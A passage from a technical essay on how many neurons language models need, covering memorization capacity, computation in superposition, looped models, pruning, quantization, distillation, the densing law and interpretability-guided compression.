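| GPT-2 XL | 3,200 | 0.8 kB | 1.4 kB |
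| GPT-3 | 24,576 | 6.1 kB | 11.1 kB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21,504 | 5.4 kB | 9.7 kB |
| Kimi K3 (routed experts) | 10,752 | 2.7 kB | 4.8 kB |

A neuron in GPT-3 can hold nearly eight times as much as one in GPT-2 XL, and more than twice as much as one in Kimi K3. At 2 bits per parameter, each GPT-3 neuron would have room for facts about almost 1,000 invented people. Neuron counts alone therefore don't show how much more one model can hold than another.

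These figures are extrapolations, since nobody ran the capacity tests on models of this size. They are also averages, and a model doesn't keep a particular set of people in a particular neuron. It doesn't need neurons to store facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all feed-forward layers, and with them all the neurons, the remaining attention layers still held about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. After 100 exposures, removing the neurons cut the figure by a factor of more than 1.5. Tan and colleagues also found that feed-forward parameters store information more easily than attention parameters. They compared two adapters of about the same size, and the one attached to the feed-forward layers held 3.1 bits per parameter, while the one attached to attention held 2.0.

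In a mixture of experts, neurons that don't run for a given token still add storage. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time. The capacity of these models was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models of the same total size. On this evidence, most of the 72 million neurons in DeepSeek-V4-Pro could hold knowledge, even though only 1.3 million run for each token.

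Storage doesn't show the diminishing returns in step 2 of the argument. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the next million parameters hold as much as the last million. Storage even grows faster than the neuron count in a model that grows in the usual way, because its neurons gain connections. If a model grows as the Chinchilla models do, doubling its neurons multiplies its parameters, and so its storage, by about 3.2. In a mixture of experts that gains experts of the same size, doubling the neurons doubles the storage. The shrinking gains in loss must then come from what the model stores, as in the quanta hypothesis, where each new skill is rarer than the one before, or from something other than storage.

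*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the same proportionality to estimate the size of closed models from the number of facts they can reproduce. These estimates can only be rough, because that number also depends on how often each fact appeared in training.

### When the model is full

Real training text contains far more information than a model can memorize. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 tokens.

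A full model can still improve. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on ordinary web text, the models memorized individual passages until they were full. Given more data than they could memorize, they memorized less about each passage and began to predict new text better. One theory the researchers give is that a model without room for every passage has to save space by using what the passages have in common. For example, a rule for multiplication takes much less space than a table of products. Bits per parameter therefore limit how many unrelated facts a model can hold, but they are a poor measure of how useful its rules are.

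### Representing features and computing with them

Neurons also compute new features from existing ones. A layer might combine "the text is in French" and "the text is an invoice" into "French invoice". Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, worked out how many neurons this takes when features share neurons.

In the main example, the input has $m$ yes-or-no features, at most two of which are active at a time. The network has to output $m'$ new features, each active only if two particular inputs are. The parameters have to record which pair belongs to which output, so counting the possible assignments gives a lower limit on the parameters' total size.

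Four inputs can form six pairs. If the network has to output three different pairs in a given order, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible tasks. Six bits of parameters have only 64 possible settings, too few for 120 tasks, so the network needs at least 7 bits. With 1 million inputs there are half a trillion pairs, and it takes about 39 bits to specify one of them. A network that outputs 1 million different pairs therefore needs at least about 39 million bits.

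In general, the parameters need on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits. If each parameter carries a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters has to grow at least as fast. Connecting $n$ neurons to another $n$ takes $n^2$ parameters, which gives

$$n^2 \gtrsim m' \log m' \quad\text{and therefore}\quad m' \lesssim \frac{n^2}{\log n}$$

where the symbols $\gtrsim$ and $\lesssim$ leave out constant factors. At 2 bits per parameter, the 39 million bits in the example require 19 million parameters, which would fit in a square layer with about 4,400 neurons. That is the minimum from counting alone, and a network that actually does the job would need more.

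Representing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of neurons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Going from a million features to a trillion would double the neurons needed to represent them, but raise the minimum needed to compute them about 1,400-fold.

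This gap limits how densely a model can be packed. A small layer could replace an enormous one if neurons only had to represent features, but the features also have to affect later features, and that takes parameters roughly in proportion to the number of features. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes. Doubling the neurons in a square layer quadruples its parameters and allows nearly four times as many features, so the returns per parameter are almost constant here too.

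### Does the limit apply to language models?

The counting argument holds for any activation function and any arrangement of the layers, and a version of it still holds if the network is wrong on up to nearly half of its inputs. But it applies to a design that must handle every possible list of pairs. One sentence is enough to describe an orderly list in which output 1 combines inputs 1 and 2, output 2 combines inputs 2 and 3, and so on. If the features of language follow patterns like this, a real network could need fewer parameters. The limit is also weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

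It's hard to say how close language models are to such a limit. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could hold about 630 billion bits. That would leave room for nearly 10 billion features if each combined two others, but fewer than 300 million if each combined 100 others, because recording which 100 would take about 2,300 bits per feature. Adler and Shavit cite an Anthropic study that found about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers suspected that the full number was orders of magnitude higher.

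### Networks that share neurons

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to their limit, using on the order of $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$ neurons. In the basic version, each output is assigned a random set of neurons. Each of the output's two inputs, when active, adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and each neuron subtracts 1 from its total. The neurons therefore output 1 if both inputs are active and 0 if only one is. Because the sets overlap, some neurons also react to other pairs. The next step averages over the whole set, which dilutes these false signals, and a threshold removes what remains of them. Inputs that belong to many pairs are handled differently. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same arrangement in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

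*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that detects, for every pair of inputs, whether both are active. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. In the paper's design, each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs and responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons that receive both inputs of a pair shows whether that pair is active. For $m$ inputs, the number of neurons grows only as a power of $\log m$ if each input has its own dimension. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ according to the paper's theorem, although the abstract gives a looser bound of $m^{2/3}$.

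This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit, even though the layer handles about $m^2/2$ pairs with far fewer than $m$ neurons. There is only one task of this kind, handling all the pairs, so the parameters don't have to record a choice of pairs. If another layer then uses only some of the pairs, that layer needs parameters to pick them out.

Hänni and colleagues' method lets a deep network of width $d$ imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, while Adler and Shavit's allows nearly $d^2$. At a width of 10,000, that would be 1 million features with the first method and 100 million with the second, before logarithms and constant factors reduce both numbers. Adler and Shavit's method achieves the larger width because it removes the interference completely at each stage.

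Both designs need features to be sparse. In Adler and Shavit's design, the overhead grows as $v 2^v$, where $v$ is the number of features active at once. That factor is 8 for two active features but 10,240 for ten, so the design could hardly work unmodified in a language model, where many features are likely to be active together.

Trained networks may also fail to use their neurons this efficiently. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a small network had to compute 100 features with fewer than 100 neurons. When trained on the usual squared error, it learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. It learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more. The number of features that a given number of neurons computes can therefore depend on the loss used in training.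 *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that a width far below the number of features doesn't prove that a network computes in superposition, because several other mechanisms would look the same.

### Running the same neurons several times

A model can also do more computation with the same neurons by using them repeatedly. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built models called Ouro that pass each token's vector through the same stack of layers up to four times. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks.

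The gain came from using stored facts better, not from storing more. In a controlled test, looped and ordinary models both held about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining facts, for example to answer questions that required several steps. This makes sense because running a layer again adds computation but no parameters in which to store more.

Comparing Ouro with other developers' models doesn't isolate the effect of looping, since the training data differ too. *Tying the Loop* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison. A looped model called Parcae, with 770 million parameters, matched an ordinary model with 1.3 billion after training on the same data. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) reports the same split between reasoning and knowledge. Looping improved performance on mathematics but did little for common-sense questions, which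 require more knowledge of the world. It is still unclear whether this holds for models with many billions of parameters.

Looping saves memory but not computation. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computing as one pass through 5.6 billion, which is more than the 4-billion-parameter model needs. A looped model could therefore reason as well as the larger model with a third of the neurons, but each neuron would have to run up to four times as often.

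### Where there is room for denser packing

Models seem to have little room for unrelated facts. None of these experiments stored much more than 4 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem showing that roughly $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to memorize $N$ facts. But $N$ independent facts contain at least $N$ bits, so each parameter would have to hold about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, or 1,000 bits for a million facts. Ordinary training stores far less than this, and doubling the memory for each parameter raised capacity by only 9%.

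Spacing features more evenly wouldn't help much either. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measured the overlap in 40 published sets of directions, most of which sparse autoencoders extracted from language models. With the best linear method of reading the features, the average squared interference was between 0.6% and 20% above the geometric minimum, so perfect spacing would reduce it by at most 17%. These directions are already close to evenly spread, though the autoencoders may not have found the models' true features.

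There is much more room for improvement in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 40 times as many parameters, yet it scored only 30.1 on the obscure questions in SimpleQA Verified. One likely reason is that rare facts appear too seldom in the training data and among too much junk. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times in both cases. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much like the name of a trustworthy website, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Developers can add such markers without changing the model's neurons or understanding what they do.

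A model can also need less width when some facts follow from others. If Ann is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Ann's, and a model that has learned this rule needs to store only one of the two facts. Basareh and colleagues found that models needed less width for such facts than for random ones, and also for facts that followed from two others, as when a mother's parent is a grandparent. This happened only when they tuned the training carefully. With the lighter tuning common in earlier studies, the models needed as much width as for random facts, so ordinary training may fail to use regularities that would let a smaller model hold the same facts.

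## How far can models be shrunk without understanding them?

Developers often shrink language models without knowing what the individual neurons do. They can prune or quantize a finished model, distill it into a smaller one, or train a small model well from the start. Each method tests step 1 of the argument, because if a model performs as well with half the neurons, the other half were unnecessary.

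### Removing weights and neurons

Pruning starts with a score for how much each weight matters. The simplest score is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually around 1, and a weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually around 20. The larger weight adds about 0.5 to the neuron's sum and the smaller one adds about 2, but pruning by size would remove the smaller one first. KDnuggets' *Quantization and Pruning Methods to Make Your LLM Leaner* reports that pruning by size fails dramatically on large language models, even when it removes a fairly modest share of the weights.

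Two methods from 2023 do better. Wanda scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, so in the example it would remove the 0.5. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to what it was. Frantar, one of its inventors, says it was the first method fast and accurate enough to remove half the weights of models with over 100 billion parameters.

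But setting half of GPT-3's weights to zero would still leave the model with 4.7 million neurons, and a typical neuron would still have about 12,000 connections. Reducing the number of neurons requires structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers.

*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) examines the removal of whole layers. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer to a multiple-choice question after each layer. Llama 3 8B abruptly switched to favouring the right answer at layer 18 of 32, but Qwen3-4B did so only at layer 30 of 36. Models still chose the right answer when layers after the switch were removed, but performance collapsed when pruning reached earlier layers. Qwen3-4B therefore tolerated little pruning, since only a sixth of its layers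 come after the switch. The later the switch, the less pruning a model tolerated, with a correlation of −0.96.

Multiple-choice tests may overstate how many layers a model can do without. Even if the earlier layers determine its answer to a multiple-choice question, the model could still need its last layers to write a good paragraph.

### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. Four bits can encode 16 values, and a common scheme uses 15 of them for the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The developer divides the largest weight in a group by 7 to get the step size, then stores each weight as the nearest whole number of steps. With 3 bits the numbers run from −3 to 3, and with 2 bits from −1 to 1. For a group of four weights this gives:

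| Original weight | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.42 |
| −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The weights barely change at 4 bits, but at 2 bits half of them round to zero. *An empirical study of Qwen3 quantization* (2026) found a similar pattern in the performance of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which stayed competitive at moderate precision but got notably worse at language tasks at very low precision.

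Quantization saves a lot of memory. A Gemma 4 model from Google with 26 billion parameters would take up 52 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, and Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists it at 14 GB with 4 bits. The model still has as many neurons as before, but each takes up less memory.

### Where performance collapses

Gupta (2026), in *Capability-Guided Compression*, summarises a study by Ma and colleagues in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. They found that performance doesn't decline smoothly as compression increases. It holds up until some threshold and then collapses:

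| Method | Where performance collapses |
|---|---|
| Structured pruning | 30–45% removed |
| Pruning of single weights | 55–65% removed |
| Quantization | 3 bits per weight |
| Low-rank decomposition | 16–40% fewer parameters |

Low-rank decomposition replaces a large table of weights with the product of two narrow ones. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, while two tables of 4,096 by 1,024 have 8.4 million in total. Ma and colleagues attribute the thresholds to redundancy, which absorbs the damage until it is used up.

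The limit of 3 bits is consistent with the capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, since 4 bits would be just enough to hold that much and 3 would be too few. The match could be partly coincidence, because a model that doesn't use its full capacity might need fewer bits.

Of these methods, structured pruning is the most relevant to neuron counts. If its range applied to GPT-3, the model could shrink from 4.7 million neurons to between 2.6 and 3.3 million before its performance collapsed. Critics of the argument might hope for a much larger reduction.

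*A study and formal framework of the composability of LLM compression techniques* finds that combining methods could cut a model's size by more than 90% while maintaining performance. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 saves 75%, so pruning would have to remove 60% of the weights to bring the total saving to 90%. That is in the middle of the range where pruning alone makes performance collapse. If the developer removes single weights, the file also has to record which ones are left, which takes about one bit per original weight and reduces the total saving to 84%. So most of the 90% would come from storing each weight in fewer bits, and the rest would require pruning close to or beyond the usual limit.

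### What does a compressed model lose first?

Many compression studies measure only perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss in nats. Gupta warns that perplexity can stay almost the same while a model loses its ability to reason, and that models with similar perplexity can differ a lot on questions that require knowledge.

In Gupta's own experiment, removing the smaller half of the weights in one part of GPT-2 Medium's attention layers raised its perplexity from 26.68 to 27.57, an increase in loss of 0.033 nats per token. Perplexity is an average, so we can't tell from it whether the model became slightly worse at everything or lost 5 nats on one token in 150, perhaps the tokens that require arithmetic.

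The damage is also worse than it seems, because the pruning removed only about 12.6 million of the model's 355 million parameters, and no neurons. By Kaplan's formula, training a model from scratch with that many fewer parameters would raise the loss about a third as much as the pruning did.

Nobody has clearly established which abilities a model loses first when it is shrunk. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger) notes that comparisons of compression methods have mostly used tests of knowledge, which could miss a loss of reasoning. The ability to complete long tasks is probably the most fragile, because errors compound. A fall in accuracy from 99.5% to 99% per step would hardly show on a short test, but it would halve the length of task the model can complete.

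### Imitating a larger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose the training text reads "I take my coffee with milk". In ordinary training, the model learns only that "milk" came next. A teacher might give "milk" a probability of 0.5, "sugar" 0.3 and "cream" 0.1, and the student learns to match all of these numbers. Its loss on this token is

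$$-\sum_t p_t \ln q_t$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $t$. The student therefore gets more information from each token of text. A simpler method is to train the student on text that the teacher has written.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compares several compressed models with the originals by their density, which is a model's effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2.

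Developers used pruning and distillation to turn Llama 3.1 8B into models with about 4, 3 and 1 billion parameters. All three had a lower density than the original, so the 4-billion model, which is half the original's size, has less than half its effective size. Gemma 2 9B, which Google distilled from a model with 27 billion parameters, was the only compressed model with a higher density than its original. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers didn't train the other small models for long enough. Distillation also requires training the large model first.

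### More text instead of more neurons

A developer can also train a small model on more text than is optimal for compute. The compute-optimal size gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model costs more to train to the same loss and less to run. With the corrected Chinchilla formula, one can work out how much text a smaller model needs to match Chinchilla's loss:

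| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 17.5 billion | 30 trillion | 5.3 | 0.25 |
| 10.7 billion | unlimited | unlimited | 0.15 |

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes two. The 35-billion-parameter model therefore saves enough compute to offset its extra training after processing about 2.6 trillion tokens. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day would process that many in under three days.

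But more text can replace only so many parameters. Halving Chinchilla's size takes moderately more text, and quartering it takes much more. Below 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of extra text would be enough to match Chinchilla, because the loss from limited size alone is larger than Chinchilla's whole reducible loss. A model smaller than that would need better text or a better design. The exact figures are uncertain, since the last two rows extend the formula well beyond its data.

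Training a good small model can work better than compressing a large one. Hugging Face's comparison includes GLM-4.6, a large Chinese model that takes up about 110 GB even at roughly 2 bits per weight, and scores 33 on an index of many benchmarks. The newer Gemma 4 model in 14 GB scores 31. (Benchmark indexes usually test uncompressed models, so GLM-4.6 may do worse in its compressed form.)

### Frontier models shrank and then grew

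The Epoch AI newsletter *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Erdil inferred the sizes of the newer models from their speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo at up to about 55 tokens per second for $30. He modelled how fast and cheaply scaled-down versions of GPT-4 would run, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. He says the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.

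Erdil gives several reasons for this. Demand rose sharply after ChatGPT, and developers spent much more on running their models, so smaller models trained on more text became attractive. The Chinchilla results also gave developers a reason to train smaller models, and distillation made those models better. Longer reasoning added to the demand for small models, because a model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer has to be fast and cheap to run.

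He didn't expect models to keep shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. The open models of 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, slightly below his estimate for GPT-4, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Even if developers can match an old model with fewer neurons, they may still prefer to build a larger, better one.

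### Doubling every three and a half months?

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3 4B reached about 3 in 2024. In the researchers' fitted trend, which they call the densing law, the highest density doubles every 3.3 months. MiniCPM 2.4B, released four months after Mistral 7B, matched it with about a third of the parameters. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

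Density also rises with the amount of training text, so a higher density doesn't necessarily mean that neurons are packed better. Xiao and colleagues' reference model is trained on 1 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model's density would be 2.9 without any improvement in design or in the quality of the text.

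More text could therefore account for about a factor of 3 in the thirtyfold rise. Xiao and colleagues also attribute some of the rise to better text. A model trained on enough text could beat reference models of any size, because they would all have too little training data. Its density would then be undefined.

The trend can't have continued at that speed for long. Doubling every 3.5 months would raise density more than a thousandfold in three years, so a 2026 model with about 56 million parameters would match a 2023 model with 70 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a more modest example, in which a 2026 model needs 7 billion parameters to match a 2023 model with 70 billion. That is a tenfold gain in three years, or a doubling about every 11 months.

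### Have newer models packed in more facts?

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI argues that only some abilities can be fitted into fewer parameters. A better design may let a model reason with fewer parameters, but a model can't derive the year a particular bridge opened, so it has to store that fact.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for founding years, and others for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li sorted the questions using a series of six models, from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to level 4 if the fourth model answers it and the third doesn't. Across 93 open models with known sizes, ten times the parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better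 than the number of active parameters, as one would expect if the idle experts store facts.

To see whether newer models know more for their size, Li fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = b_0 + b_1 \log_{10} N + b_2 \times \text{months}$$

to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. $N$ is the number of parameters, and $b_1$ is about 0.149, so doubling a model adds 4.5 points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should therefore gain 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

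This rules out the densing law for obscure facts, but not slower progress. At 0.33 points a month, the number of parameters needed for a given score would halve about every 14 months.

Some features of the test could also hide progress. Li dropped questions that a smaller model on the ladder answered and a larger one didn't, which favours questions where success depends on model size. A model also gets no credit when it declines to answer, which is probably why Claude Opus 4.8 scores like an open model with 236 billion parameters while the earlier Opus 4.6 scores like one with 1.3 trillion. If newer open models decline more often too, their scores understate their knowledge.

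GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which scored 68.6% and 65.4%, don't fit the flat trend very well. If Erdil's sizes are right, GPT-4o is nine times smaller than GPT-4, so it should have scored about 15 points lower instead of 3, and it holds far more facts per parameter. But the test's curve puts the two models at about 620 and 390 billion parameters, and its estimates can be off by a factor of about 3 in either direction. The same curve puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion, so the largest closed models may well be larger than GPT-4 too.

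A flat trend doesn't mean that models can't store more facts, either, since many are larger than the 7 billion parameters that Allen-Zhu and Li consider enough to store the English Wikipedia. Li's results also suggest that models miss facts which their training text rarely states. For well-known places and institutions, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% about founding years. A famous bridge comes up thousands of times, but few of those texts give the year it opened. Better training text could therefore raise the number of facts per parameter, even if it hasn't done so yet.

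### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

Li repeated the fit with scores that developers had published for other tests:

| Test | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 10 | 0.03 points |

Models of a fixed size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. That supports the view that reasoning compresses better than factual knowledge, although the SimpleQA result is based on only ten models. But some of the gain on GPQA could come from longer reasoning. A model that writes several pages before it answers uses the same neurons many more times, so it needs fewer neurons but more computing power per question.

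Published scores may also overstate the gains. Xiao and colleagues warn that developers often include practice questions in the training text, and that some optimise their models for the benchmarks. Leaked test questions may be less of a problem, since *The Contamination Paradox* cites work finding that they have little or no effect on models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal, as most small, dense models are. The effect of practising on similar questions is harder to rule out. Such practice could raise a model's score on a science exam more than it improves the model's ability in science, and it would do little to help the model recall the founding years of obscure journals.

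### How many neurons does present performance need?

Newer models can clearly match older ones with fewer neurons. Erdil reports that Llama 3.3 70B did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. Its published design has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, or 2.3 million in total. That is half as many as GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020. Meta achieved this with more and better training text, without first working out what the neurons do.

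Removing neurons from a finished model is less promising, since performance collapses once structured pruning has removed 30 to 45% of them. Most of the redundancy in step 1 therefore comes from how developers train models, rather than from neurons they could delete afterwards.

Recall of obscure facts is the strongest case for needing many neurons. On Li's curve, a model with a tenth of the parameters scores 16 percentage points lower on such questions, and three years of progress have hardly changed that gap. But a small model could look up a fact such as the year a bridge opened, so whether the extra neurons are necessary depends on whether the model has to recall the fact from memory.

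## Can interpretability shrink them further?

The compression methods above work without any knowledge of what a model's neurons do. A developer who had that knowledge could try to do better in three ways:

- removing parts that turn out to be unimportant
- rewriting something the model has learned in a shorter form, such as a few lines of code
- designing a better kind of network, using what researchers have learned from existing ones

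The reply to the argument about diminishing returns depends on at least one of these working for general-purpose models. Understanding a model isn't enough, because a full explanation could just as well show that the model needs every neuron it has.

### Using features to decide what to prune

Ordinary pruning scores depend on the sizes of weights and their inputs. An attention head that combines several facts could therefore get the same score as one that copies names. Gupta proposes Capability-Guided Compression, which instead scores heads by how much they do.

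Gupta trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the 384 attention heads in GPT-2 Medium to find out what the heads do. For every token, the autoencoder represents a head's output, a vector of 64 numbers, using 25 of 512 features. A head has a high capability density score if it uses many different features, uses them about equally often, and uses similar ones on different kinds of text. Gupta argues that such a head has little redundancy, so pruning should spare it and cut more from the others.

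The pruning of GPT-2 Medium described above cut all heads equally. Gupta compared it with two unequal ways of dividing the same total:

| Cuts | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.68 | |
| Equal for all heads | 27.57 | 0.033 |
| Smaller for high-density heads | 27.87 | 0.044 |
| Larger for high-density heads | 27.86 | 0.043 |

Pruning guided by the score did a third more damage than equal cuts. It also did no better than pruning with the score reversed, so the score was no use for deciding where to cut. Gupta then removed the heads one at a time and found no significant correlation between density and damage.

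Gupta suggests that GPT-2 Medium was a poor test because its heads are too similar (all scored between 0.63 and 0.80), the autoencoders learned from only 65,536 tokens, and perplexity could miss a benefit to reasoning. These could plausibly explain why the experiment missed a real effect, but they aren't evidence that the effect exists. Gupta ran no reasoning tests and only predicts gains on larger models such as Llama 2 7B. The one positive finding is that density is almost uncorrelated with Wanda's scores, so it measures something new, but random numbers would also be uncorrelated with those scores.

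### Two hundred neurons for grammar

Some results suggest that much larger cuts may be possible. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, chooses between singular and plural verb forms. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". They estimated how much each neuron contributes to this difference, kept the top contributors running and froze all other neurons at their average output.

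About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice. With a better method of estimating the contributions, about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. When the researchers froze those 200 instead and let the others run, the preference almost disappeared.

The model has 458,752 neurons, so 200 is only 0.04% of them. For this task, a developer could do without the rest, since a frozen neuron adds the same thing every time and a constant could replace it. But the resulting model could do little except choose verb forms in four kinds of simple sentence. Even that would depend on the attention layers, which kept running in full, and on the frozen averages, which came from sentences of the same kind.

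A general model also needs every other skill. If each skill used its own 200 neurons, Llama 3.1 8B would have room for about 2,300 skills, which is surely too few. So skills must share neurons, and removing the neurons that one skill doesn't use would damage many other skills.

Small circuits are more useful for checking how a model reaches an answer. In another of Arora and colleagues' tasks, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. A small set of neurons represented the state, which was the intermediate step, and changing their activity changed the answer.

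### Skills that share neurons

A developer who only wants a specialist model could accept damage to its other skills. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested whether pruning can turn a general network into a specialist.

The researchers began with small networks that had learned two unrelated groups of tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether certain input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers removed the neurons that mattered least to the first group until a little extra training could no longer restore performance on that group. This should have eliminated the second group, but the networks could often relearn part of it because the two groups had been sharing neurons. The amount of sharing varied a lot from one training run to the next.

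The researchers then pruned Llama 3.2 1B to make a model that predicts only Python code. Testing the removal of every neuron separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect on the loss $L$ from the gradient:

$$\hat{s} = \left|\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,(-\theta_i)\right|$$

The sum runs over the weights $\theta_i$ of one neuron. If a weight is 0.5 and the loss rises by 0.02 per unit increase in that weight, setting the weight to zero should lower the loss by about 0.01. A neuron with a score near zero should be safe to remove.

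When Michaud and colleagues removed even a few neurons, the loss rose quickly, but a fairly small amount of further training on Python brought it back down. After that training, removing random parts worked about as well as removing those with the lowest scores, so knowing which neurons mattered for Python gave almost no advantage once the developer could retrain the model. They suggest that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that can be found with this score.

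For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models still predicted Python better than models trained from scratch or distilled from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers call this result tentative because they didn't tune the training settings for each method or test what else the pruned models could do. The result suggests that a large model is a good starting point for a small, specialized one, even if nobody knows what the large model's parts do.

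A large general model may even be a necessary starting point. Another toy experiment used four simple tasks and a harder one that combined them. Of the 40 networks that practised all five, 27 learned the harder task, compared with none of the 40 that practised only the harder task, even after 2 billion examples. The task is artificial, and specialists such as self-driving systems do well without broad training on text. But where this effect occurs, a developer who ends up with a small model could not necessarily have trained a small one from the start.

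A developer can also train a network so that its skills are easier to separate. Michaud and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that takes the square root of the sum of each neuron's squared weights, then adds up the results across neurons. Weights of 3 and 4 add 5 to the penalty if they belong to the same neuron and 7 if they belong to different neurons, so training tends to concentrate a skill in a few neurons and push the weights of the others toward zero. In the toy networks, this allowed more pruning and permanently removed the ability to do the unwanted tasks. In the language model, pruning and then retraining was more efficient than using the penalty.

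### From networks to programs

Some learned computations can be described much more briefly than the networks that carry them out. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. These networks read a list one item at a time and use a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, as their memory.

In one task, the network adds two binary numbers. At each position it receives one bit from each number, and it has to output a bit of the sum and store whether to carry a one. The researchers plotted the hidden states from many additions and found four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. Small differences within a cluster don't matter, so MIPS can replace each hidden state with two bits and write down a table of the next state for every state and input. It then searches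 for a short formula that gives the same table. For input bits $a$ and $b$ and a carry $c$, the output is 1 if $a + b + c$ is odd, and the new carry is 1 if that total is at least 2.

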